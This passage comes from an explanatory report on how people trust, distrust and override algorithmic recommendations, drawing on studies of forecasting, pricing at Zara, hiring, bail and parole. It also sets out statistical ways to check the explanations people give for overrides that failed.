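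Self-image cannot be the whole cause either. In another of the studies, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. People seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, as one would expect if self-image plays some part, but Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this compares separate experiments.

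### The same results from an AI, a person and a die

If people judge algorithms more harshly than humans, they should draw different conclusions from identical results. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analysed answers from 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and said after each sequence whether they would count on the next result being a success. Some participants learned that the results were an AI model's predictions of share prices, others that they were a person's predictions, and others that they were rolls of a die. All three groups saw the same sequences.

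The researchers paired each sequence with a version in which successes and failures were swapped. People who thought the results came from a human forecaster were 61 percentage points more likely to count on another success when most of the results were successes than when most were failures. The difference was 56 points for the AI and 30 for the die. Herold and colleagues describe the AI as "quasi-human" in people's eyes because the response to it fell between those to the human and the die.

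The gap between the AI and the human forecaster is uncertain. It was statistically significant in a regression that used every answer separately, but not when the researchers compared each participant's average response. In both analyses, failures did not reduce reliance on the AI more than reliance on the human. In the regression, people were slightly less likely to rely on the human than on the AI after a run of mostly failures.

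This finding does not necessarily contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions study, because the two experiments tested different things. Herold and colleagues' participants judged one source at a time and had no forecasts of their own to compare with it. They may also have expected anyone's share price forecasts to be wrong often, whereas participants in the admissions study began with very high expectations of the model.

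At the end of the experiment, participants chose whether to see one more sequence from an AI or from a person. Of those who had watched dice, 79% to 84% chose the AI, depending on whether they had just received good or bad feedback about their own guesses. Of those who had watched an AI, only 47% to 65% did, even though half the results they saw were successes. Watching human forecasters with the same record did not make people favour the AI any more than watching dice did.

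Participants in Herold and colleagues' experiment earned money for guessing correctly whether the next prediction would succeed or fail, so a reliably wrong AI would have been as useful to them as a reliably right one. This gave them a different reason to choose a source from that of people who turn away from an AI after seeing its mistakes. The experiment measured expectations about the source, and participants had no advice to reject or decision to explain.

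### Mistakes on cases that look easy

The type of mistake also affects how much people learn from it. Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, propose that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so conclude too much when an AI fails at tasks humans find easy or succeeds at tasks they find hard. Raux and Dreyfuss report strong evidence for this from laboratory experiments. In their field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust in it after answers that were less similar to what they expected, even when those answers were no less informative.

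A planner who judges software as if it were a colleague can give it up much too soon after one mistake on an easy case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good colleague gets 1% of easy cases wrong and a poor colleague gets 20% wrong. A planner who thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is poor should raise this to 83% after seeing one such mistake. But the software's errors may have nothing to do with how easy a case looks to a person. If good software gets 10% of these cases wrong and poor software gets 20% wrong, the same mistake should raise the planner's estimate from 20% to only 33%.

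*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on those described as "difficult" or "impossible". The paper suggests this is because errors on easy tasks are more surprising and make users less certain of how well the tool performs. A review of earlier work in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) says that people seem to use their own eyesight to guess what an AI can see, so they tend to distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability if it misses something that looks obvious to them.

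This matters for overrides because supervisors are most likely to catch obvious mistakes. A clinician who sees several odd doses, like the sepsis model's 75 millilitres, may reasonably reject each one, but then conclude that the model is also bad at judging which patients need fluid. Supervisors are less likely to notice when an algorithm gets a hard case right, especially where verification bias hides the result.

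People also struggle to learn that an algorithm is good at some things and bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. That may be why managers at the pharmaceutical company Fildes and Goodwin studied let failures around special events lower their opinion of the software in ordinary months.

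### Learning when to ask for help

People can learn to use an imperfect algorithm selectively if they know how accurate it is. In one series of experiments, psychology students in Sydney judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. An algorithm was right 70% of the time, whether the trial was easy or hard, and the researchers told students so. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy trials but did little better than guessing on hard ones, so they did best by ignoring the algorithm on easy trials and following it on hard ones.

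When 162 students had to press a key to see the algorithm's answer, they did so on only 8% of easy trials. On hard trials, they asked for it 30% of the time if they had practised only easy trials and 40% if they had also practised hard ones. Showing them a summary of their scores after each block had no overall effect. Practising hard trials may have taught students how much they needed help, though it did not make them better at the task.

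In another experiment, 65 students practised on hard trials and received regular reports of their own scores and the algorithm's. The researchers also told half of the students that they could get 70% of the hard trials right by using the algorithm. Those students asked for its answer on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even after hearing the best strategy, students relied on themselves in more than four out of ten hard trials. Some said they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

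Among 73 students who had asked for the algorithm's help with an easy trial near the start, those who saw it make more mistakes early on did not clearly avoid it later on hard trials. Knowing in advance that it would be wrong 30% of the time may have made its mistakes less alarming. But these students had chosen to ask for its answers, so they may have been more open to using it than other students.

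Students could usually tell whether an answer they had rejected was right on easy trials but not on hard ones, where they received at most a total score at the end of the block. The researchers measured how often students asked for and followed the algorithm's answers, but did not ask them to explain the results.

### Finding out that rejected advice was right

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska describe the missing situation directly, though only as an imagined one. They asked 212 people to imagine being someone who was buying an airline ticket, a winter jacket or shares, with advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every story ended badly. For half the participants, the buyer had followed advice that proved wrong, and for the other half, the buyer had rejected advice that proved right, for example by buying a ticket immediately when the adviser had said to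 wait, and then seeing the price fall.

After reading a story in which someone rejected advice that proved right, participants were fairly willing to take the same adviser's advice next time (an average of 3.75 on a five-point scale). The average was only 1.95 when the person had followed advice that proved wrong. So people can, at least when imagining the situation, treat a mistaken rejection as a reason to take the adviser's advice in future. When the rejected advice had proved right, participants were somewhat less willing to take advice again from the algorithm (3.56) than from the expert (3.95). Stachowicz and Idzikowska found no clear sign that this preference for the expert depended on whether the person in the story had rejected or followed the advice.

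The study cannot separate the effect of rejecting advice from the effect of that advice being right, because the rejected advice was always right and the followed advice was always wrong. It also did not measure how willing participants were to use each adviser before they knew the outcome, so the difference between 3.75 and 1.95 does not show how much anyone's opinion changed.

Unusually, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked about attribution. Their questionnaire covered how far the person in the story was responsible for the bad outcome and how far outside causes were. But they averaged each answer with the answer to a question about how things might have gone differently, producing one score for regret and another for disappointment. The answers in each pair did not agree well, so the averages are poor measures of regret, disappointment and attribution. Neither score differed clearly between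 the algorithm and the expert when the person had rejected the advice.

Even separate answers would not have shown what participants thought of the algorithm, because neither blaming the buyer nor blaming outside causes implies a particular opinion of it. The decision to reject the advice was also part of the story, so participants had no judgement of their own to defend when the price fell.

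## What do outcome records show about overrides?

Stachowicz and Idzikowska could tell their participants that the rejected advice had been right, but an organisation has to work out from its outcome records whether it was. To do this, an analyst needs to know what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation, and most records don't contain that.

Demand planners' records usually show whether the planner or the algorithm was right, because sales don't depend on which forecast the company used, except through stockouts and extra sales effort. Records are less complete for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence in the city, so if a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can find out which of them was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi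 (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. It is similar to the verification bias that kept the doctor in the biopsy model from learning about her machine, but here the researchers lack the results too.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a second difficulty, the omitted payoff problem. The decision-maker may have wanted something other than the outcome the analyst measures. A judge may care about just punishment as well as the risk of reoffending, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction of that risk may instead reflect the judge's view of what punishment is just.

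### Scoring both forecasts

Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that a human adjustment makes to a statistical forecast. For the planner who raised the forecast from 600 to 650 before sales of 580, it was minus 50 units. Fildes and colleagues analysed their 147,000 pooled forecasts this way and found that adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets.

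Random adjustments would do worse than this, even though the result may sound like a coin toss. They would go in the wrong direction half the time and sometimes overshoot badly in the right one, so over many months they would make the forecasts for almost every product less accurate on average. The planners were therefore contributing something useful on many of the products they improved.

Their contribution may not have come from private information, for which Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence. Suppose the software forecasts too high every month for a product in decline. A planner who cuts each forecast by a tenth could beat it using only the sales history the software already has.

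The effect of adjustments on accuracy also varied with their direction and size. Fildes and colleagues found that lowering a forecast typically improved it, particularly if the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse. An earlier study by Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), covered more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments increased accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy.

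One would expect large, successful cuts to forecasts from planners who know, for example, that a customer has cancelled an order. Small changes that make forecasts less accurate look more like tinkering. Raising forecasts also works less well than lowering them. Optimism, or the wish to avoid running out of stock, is a likelier explanation for this difference than private information alone, because planners presumably hear good news as well as bad.

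Fildes and colleagues also improved the adjusted forecasts by correcting for bias. This works only if the errors tend to be in the same direction, so bad luck cannot explain all of the planners' errors.

### Clearance prices at Zara

A company that overrides a recommended price sees what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at the recommended price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied such overrides at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. A manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut, and cannot raise them again during the sale.

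Zara's managers used to set clearance prices by a rule of thumb. They cut a price if the stock would outlast the clearance period at its current rate of sale, and they usually aimed to sell at least 90% of it. They also merged groups of products into a single price group, which left them with fewer prices to set. In 2008 Zara adopted software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, even if some stock remains unsold. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

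In the clearance sale for the autumn and winter season of 2010, which covered 56 countries, managers often did not follow the software's advice. The company had linked their incentive pay to revenue and expected them to follow the software willingly.

| Manager's decision | Countries where Zara owned the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
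| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The median price cut that the software recommended was zero, while the median cut that managers made was almost 20%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca then found that, in countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would take to sell out raised the probability that a manager would override the software by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39%. The effect in franchise countries was similar. The software's screen displayed the stock and sales figures, so managers were not using private information here, and they seem to have kept to their old rule.

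The number of prices to set also mattered. For each extra price group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to override a recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Having more prices to set does not give a manager more knowledge of any one product. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own stores simplified the work by merging prices, as they always had, while franchise managers left more of it to the software.

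The overrides' effect on revenue is harder to determine. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that managers who overrode the software more often brought in less revenue. But slow-selling stock both prompts overrides and brings in less money, so a country with a poor season would show many overrides and low revenue even if the overrides did no harm. The pilot is better evidence that the software helped, but it did not compare individual overrides with the prices they replaced.

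Zara changed the software's screen twice to draw managers' attention to revenue. In 2011 it added the sale's revenue to date, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. A year later Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the software more often, by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

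The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Part of this contrast may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high or low adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. That would not explain the overall increase. But Zara made the changes everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, who describe their results as preliminary, had to use the managers of Zara's own stores as a comparison group, even though those managers had helped to develop the screen.

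A manager who has sold every coat by the last week may regard the sale as a success and see no failure to explain, even if higher prices would have earned more. Showing the revenue percentage alone did little to change this, perhaps because managers could not tell whether the figure was good. Last year's figure gave them something to compare it with, but neither figure showed what the recommended prices would have earned. Managers who began to follow the software more often therefore could not have learned from the new screen which of their overrides had failed.

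Companies can fill this gap with an experiment that allows overrides in some cases and not in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how such discretion affected profits at a retailer of car spare parts. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list an earlier version of that paper among studies that link deviations to worse outcomes. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on price overrides at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products. Such experiments can measure the value of allowing overrides across many decisions, but a merchant still cannot look up what would have happened if a particular decision had gone the other way.

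### Hiring the people a manager passed over

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a way to recover some of the missing results in hiring. Their working paper, as described by the trade publication Carrier Management, covered more than 300,000 hires at 15 companies for low-skill service jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. Applicants took a test of skills, personality and fit for the job, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. On average, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows stayed 17 days longer than reds. The median stay was about three months.

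Recruiters sometimes hired an applicant rated yellow while applicants rated green were available. Normally nobody would know how the greens they passed over would have done, but the companies later hired some of them for other openings. These greens stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them. If recruiters had noticed hidden faults in these greens, the greens should have done badly once hired.

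The comparison is imperfect because applicants who are still available for a later opening may have had fewer other offers, and so more reason to stay. But its result matches the overall pattern, in which hires tended to leave sooner the more their managers overrode the recommendations.

Six of the companies recorded productivity measures, such as calls completed or data entered per hour. The yellows hired as exceptions did no better on these measures than their colleagues, and in some cases did worse. This is evidence against any claim by recruiters that they chose these workers for their productivity, and it partly addresses the omitted payoff problem.

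For a job that lasts three months, an 8% difference in length is about a week. No recruiter would notice that from experience, so recruiters could make worse choices for years without seeing anything that seemed to need explaining.

### Bail decisions with half the results missing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of overrides with missing outcomes. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

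The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. This reduces the omitted payoff problem but leaves the missing results. If the researchers had simply assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They narrowed this range in four steps:

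1. Which judge heard a case was close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but the strictest released just over 70% of them and the most lenient more than 95%.
2. The researchers drew a line relating the judges' release rates to the misconduct rates of the people they released. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gave an estimate of how many defendants would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone.
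3. They repeated this for defendants at or below each risk score. The results show what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released only the people it rated safest.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge can have few failures simply by releasing few people.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a person and an algorithm can together do better than the algorithm alone. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases also predicted performance in the second half, which suggests that the differences between judges were not due only to luck. The researchers could not reliably measure how good each judge was, so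 the 10% is an estimate for the group and does not identify which judges did better.

The researchers also report that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This finding is less certain. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, while 15.9% of those released actually did. If those figures are exact, judges detained people who were less likely to misbehave than the people they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true rate could easily be 15.9%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

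As in the biopsy model, only one kind of override can visibly fail, here releasing someone against the algorithm's advice. After years of work, judges could believe that they had erred only by being too lenient.

The tool in this court added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, then converted the totals to scores from 1 to 6. These simple bail scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools worldwide rely on older statistical methods, and they found only one working system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Results from the older tools may not apply to overrides of newer systems, which may use different information and make different kinds of mistake.

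Judges do not always do worse than the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without scores. Analysis of the same research found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions, apparently because it recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who overrode the tool may well have been correcting it. But the trial randomised who saw the advice, not who overrode it, so it does not directly measure the effect of overrides.

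### Overrides that change the result

Parole officers in the US state of Georgia can override an algorithm that recommends how closely to supervise someone after prison. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people with risk scores near the boundaries between supervision levels. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people supervised more closely than recommended, 63% of those supervised less closely, and 62% of those for whom officers had followed the algorithm.

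These raw figures could reflect differences between the parolees, so Assamidanov and Powell also used random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. They found that closer supervision reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect.

Outcome records suggest that officers can identify factors the algorithm misses. But an officer who overrides the algorithm changes how the state treats the parolee. Suppose an officer thinks a man is more dangerous than his score implies and supervises him closely, and the man is not arrested. The officer may have recognised a danger and prevented it, or the man may never have been dangerous. Closer supervision might also have helped anyone with the same score, in which case the officer's judgement of this man added nothing. To show that officers chose well, researchers would need to find that closer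 supervision helped the people officers picked more than it would have helped others.

Doctors' decisions raise the same difficulty, because treatment is supposed to change what happens to the patient. The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues review mostly concerns written guidelines, which differ somewhat from an algorithm's recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) examined departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, and concluded that measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most of the departures. However, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. This finding is suggestive, but it does not show that the doctors or their relatives were healthier as a result.

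### What the judges knew and what they believed

A person whose overrides help on average may have private information, but a claim to such information is less credible if the overrides hurt on average. Angelova and colleagues could test for such information more closely because the bail judges they studied generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The report included facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from court staff.

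The researchers divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a smaller group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the facts available to it. Override rates alone therefore could not show which judges were good at overriding it.

The researchers separated the groups by building a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the facts available to the first one. This model captures how judges usually respond to those facts and omits anything else that influenced them in a particular case. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they seem to have been responding to something relevant that it omitted. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means that, on average, they would have improved by deciding as they usually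 did and ignoring whatever made a case seem special.

Some information in the reports misled the weaker judges, who gave too much weight to an out-of-state address even though it did little to predict misconduct. They also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in later cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

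None of this shows what the judges thought of the algorithm, since a judge may override it out of distrust or for other reasons. A later paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges probably had more to lose from a release that went wrong just before an election. Their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have risen before each vote and fallen after it.

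Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges in their main study, so they could compare the judges' answers with how their overrides turned out. They asked the judges to rank the factors they considered when requiring a defendant to pay money for release. The weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Both groups described their use of the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, which matched the court data. In this study at least, people's stated reasons contained some information about how good their overrides were. But the judges were describing their general approach to bail. The survey did not ask them to explain any particular override, or why a defendant they had released against the algorithm's advice was later arrested.

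## How can a stated explanation be checked?

If the survey had asked a judge why police later arrested a defendant, and the judge had answered "bad luck", nobody could have tested that answer on that case alone. An explanation can be tested when people give it for many failures, because it then implies something about other cases. The log below is invented, but an organisation that keeps outcome records could build one like it.

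As in the earlier example of keeping score, a company's planners answer yes-or-no questions about demand. The log contains 200 cases in which they overrode the software's answer. The software was right in 120 of those cases and the planners were right in the other 80.

### "It was bad luck"

If the planners and the software were equally good on these cases, each override would be like a fair coin toss. In a binomial test, the probability that 200 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 120 to 80, in either direction, is about 0.006, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole series.

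A planner who blames luck for one bad month may well be right. But if half of all outcomes were coin tosses, chance alone would have given the software only about 50 of its 120 wins. A planner who blames luck for all 120 failures is therefore almost certainly wrong about many of them.

The test needs many cases. If the software had won 12 of 20 overrides, which is also 60%, the probability would be about 0.5, and luck could easily explain the result. Even with 200 cases, a test at the usual 5% threshold would miss a true 60% win rate about one time in five.

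The test also assumes that the cases are independent, but one cancelled promotion can spoil the forecasts for ten products at once. If the log had 20 groups of ten products, and every product in a group had the same result, it would contain only 20 separate outcomes. With a milder correlation of 0.2 within each group, the probability would be about 0.09. An analyst who suspects that results are correlated should count promotions or months instead of individual products.

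Missing outcomes can distort the score just as much. Suppose the planners made another 40 overrides, but nobody knows the results because the products sold out. If the planners were right in all 40, the score would be tied at 120 each. That is an extreme assumption, but products tend to sell out when demand is high, which is when a planner who predicted high demand would be right. A longer log does not solve this problem if one kind of decision always hides the result, as detention does in the bail decisions that Angelova and colleagues studied.

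### "The market has changed"

If the whole market changed in June, as a planner claims, the software should have become less accurate after June even on the cases that planners did not override. If it was right on 82% of those cases before June and 81% afterwards, the claim has little support.

The precision with which a change can be measured depends on the number of cases. With 500 cases before the date and 500 after, the figures would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 4. With 50 on each side, even a fall of 16 points would be compatible with the figures.

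This test can also miss a real change if planners are good at noticing it. Suppose a new competitor takes customers for garden furniture only, and from June the planners override every furniture forecast. The forecasts they leave alone then include none of the affected products, so the software's accuracy on those forecasts stays the same even though the planners are right about the change. An analyst should also compare the accuracy of all furniture forecasts before and after June, whether or not anyone overrode them.

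A planner who picks the date after seeing the results can usually find one after which the software did worse. So the claim deserves more weight if the planner made it in June, or if the competitor opened in June.

### "This case was special"

To test this explanation, the analyst needs the reason that each planner recorded before the outcome. Suppose the log splits as follows:

| Reason recorded beforehand | Overrides | Planner right | Software right |
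|---|---|---|---|
| "Special case" | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Any other reason | 120 | 30 | 90 |

The planners won 62.5% of the overrides they had marked as special but only 25% of the others, so they seem able to recognise cases that the software handles badly. "This case was special" is therefore a believable explanation for any of the 30 failures in the first group, though the planner may have misjudged the effect of the special circumstance. The same explanation for a failure in the second group has no such support, because the planner had not marked the case as special at the time.

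The split also helps in deciding what to do next. The planners overrode the software in all 200 cases and were right in 80. They would have been right in 120 if they had never overridden it, and in 140 if they had overridden it only in the 80 special cases.

All this depends on the planners having written their reasons before they saw the results. Suppose the label was unrelated to accuracy, and the planners were right 40% of the time in both groups (32 of 80 cases and 48 of 120). If they could edit the log after seeing the results, they could produce exactly the figures in the table by adding the label to 18 successes and removing it from 18 failures, which would change only 36 of the 200 entries.

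Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, tested a similar claim on real sales forecasts for individual products. They added experts' past judgements to statistical models as extra variables. If the experts had regularly responded to something relevant that the models left out, adding their judgements should have improved the models' forecasts. On average, the experts' knowledge did not appear to be associated with any variable that the models systematically omitted, although they found that including past judgement could help where a model performed poorly. This test would probably miss a fact like the professor's broken leg, because a one-off event gives the model no pattern to learn.

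### Remedies that researchers have tested

Requiring a written reason creates a record and can also improve the decision. Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment on sales-type data in which foreseeable special events disturbed the usual pattern, so people sometimes had good grounds for changing a statistical forecast. He tried three ways to discourage needless changes. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. The second required them to record a reason for each change. Both methods led people to use the statistical forecasts better and made the final forecasts more accurate. The third, which asked people for an adjustment instead of a new forecast, was less successful.

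Goodwin's experiment measured forecasts, so it doesn't show whether writing down a reason makes people explain failures more honestly later. Writing down reasons may also help less in a workplace than in a laboratory. The child-welfare staff who had to justify their overrides thought nobody used what they wrote, and many of the reasons recorded in company forecasting systems were unintelligible. Reasons chosen from a short list of categories, with space to name the particular fact, would be easier to analyse.

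Another remedy is to show people how their forecasts and the software's compare with the results. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) studied 21 managers at a large pharmaceutical company, each responsible for one country. In August and September 2007, headquarters showed the managers how they had been adjusting the software's forecasts and how accurate the adjusted forecasts had been, and taught them more about how the software worked. The study compared 8,411 forecasts from the 13 months up to September with 1,941 from the following three months.

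| | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of change, relative to the software's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Managers' average error compared with the software's | 10 units larger | 70 units smaller |

The evidence is weak for Legerstee and Franses's conclusion that accuracy "improved substantially". Measured in units, the improvement was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.066), even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Measured relative to sales, the managers went from 1.8% less accurate than the software to 0.2% less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

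The change in behaviour is clearer, though uneven. Eight of the managers changed every forecast both before and after the session, while one began to leave about 30% of forecasts alone. The average change to a forecast also hardly shrank when measured in units sold. There was no control group, so the managers may have behaved differently because of the season, or because they now knew that headquarters was watching. They also received training, accuracy figures and information about their own habits all at once, so the results cannot show which of these mattered.

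Legerstee and Franses also review earlier research, mostly laboratory experiments. This research suggests that showing forecasters only the actual outcomes is usually the least effective kind of feedback, apparently because they cannot separate random noise from their own systematic errors. Evidence is mixed on whether showing them accuracy scores helps. A comparison figure might make such scores easier to interpret, as last year's revenue perhaps did for Zara's managers.

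#### Using only what the software does not know

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied why people fail to make good use of private information even when they have it. They proposed that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

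Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the planner expects 700, and w is one half, so the final forecast is 650. If the planner's extra 100 units come from a confirmed order missing from the software's data, and the software is otherwise right, the forecast should be 700. If they come from a hunch with no predictive value, it should be 600. A planner who always averages the two forecasts therefore relies on the software too much in the first case and too little in the second.

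In an online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The experiment confirmed that people tend to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using constant weights, which increased prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used, but not how it combined that information, reduced error by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%.

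This work also suggests a way to check the explanation "I knew something the software didn't". If planners record their own forecast before seeing the software's, an analyst can calculate w for each case. If a planner moves halfway towards the software's forecast whether or not they have recorded any private information, they are not using that information to decide how far to depart from the software's forecast, even if they later say they did.

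*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much the algorithm's forecast should change to reflect their private information, which the algorithm lacks. In the paper's mathematical model, the second method is more accurate because people are inconsistent in how they use the information the algorithm already has. The advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster and shrinks if people judge their private information erratically. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

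This need not contradict Goodwin, who had less success when he asked for adjustments. Someone entering an adjustment can still base it on a hunch or on a pattern they think they see in the sales graph. Asking for the effect of one named fact rules those out, at least in principle. It also makes the planner's later explanation easier to check, because the record shows that they expected, say, 100 extra units from a particular order, and the company can look up whether the order arrived.

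### Proposals that follow from the tests

Planners could record a probability along with each reason. Suppose the planners in the log had given themselves an average 65% chance of being right. They would have expected 130 successes, but they had 80. Any one failure could be bad luck, but a shortfall of 50 suggests they were overconfident. A written probability would also guard against the kind of false memory that Fischhoff and Beyth found in students after Nixon's visits abroad.

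Planners who fear blame might protect themselves by writing 50% every time. A scoring rule can remove the advantage of doing so. One common rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A planner who believes the chance is 65% expects a penalty of about 0.23 for writing 65%, 0.25 for writing 50% and 0.29 for writing 90%, so planners do best by writing the probability they believe. This works only if managers care more about the score than about who won each disagreement.

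It would help to ask for a second probability, the chance that the software is right when it disagrees with someone on this kind of case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people underused AI predictions more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. If the same is true of planners, training that only demonstrates how good the software is would address the smaller error.

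When an override hides the outcome, an organisation could check a random sample of cases. Suppose a maintenance supervisor rejects 100 of an algorithm's recommendations to repair a machine. An engineer inspects 20 of those machines, chosen at random, and finds faults in three. The best estimate is that the algorithm was right about 15 of the 100, but with so few inspections the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38. The selection has to be random because, if the supervisor chose the machines, the sample would consist of cases that already seemed doubtful.

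Random checks could also help the doctor in the biopsy model, who lost faith in a better machine because she saw its false alarms but not the healthy patients it had correctly cleared. Suppose she tested some of the cleared patients at random and added the results to her tally without weighting them. With the model's numbers for a rare disease, she would have to test about 40% of the cleared patients for her belief in the machine to stop falling on average. She would need to test far fewer if she gave each result extra weight to represent the untested patients.

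Few doctors would biopsy apparently healthy patients to check an explanation, and few courts would release defendants at random. Other evidence is sometimes easier to get. A breast-imaging department could draw a random sample of the software's marks that its radiologists had dismissed and look at those patients' next routine mammograms. Some patients would not return, so some outcomes would still be missing, but fewer than before.

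When reviewing a failed override, companies could also ask a colleague who has not seen the outcome to read the planner's original reason and decide whether the case was special. The review group would see the result and both forecasts only after that decision. The group would need to review successful overrides in the same way, because a planner who examines only failures will find special circumstances only there.

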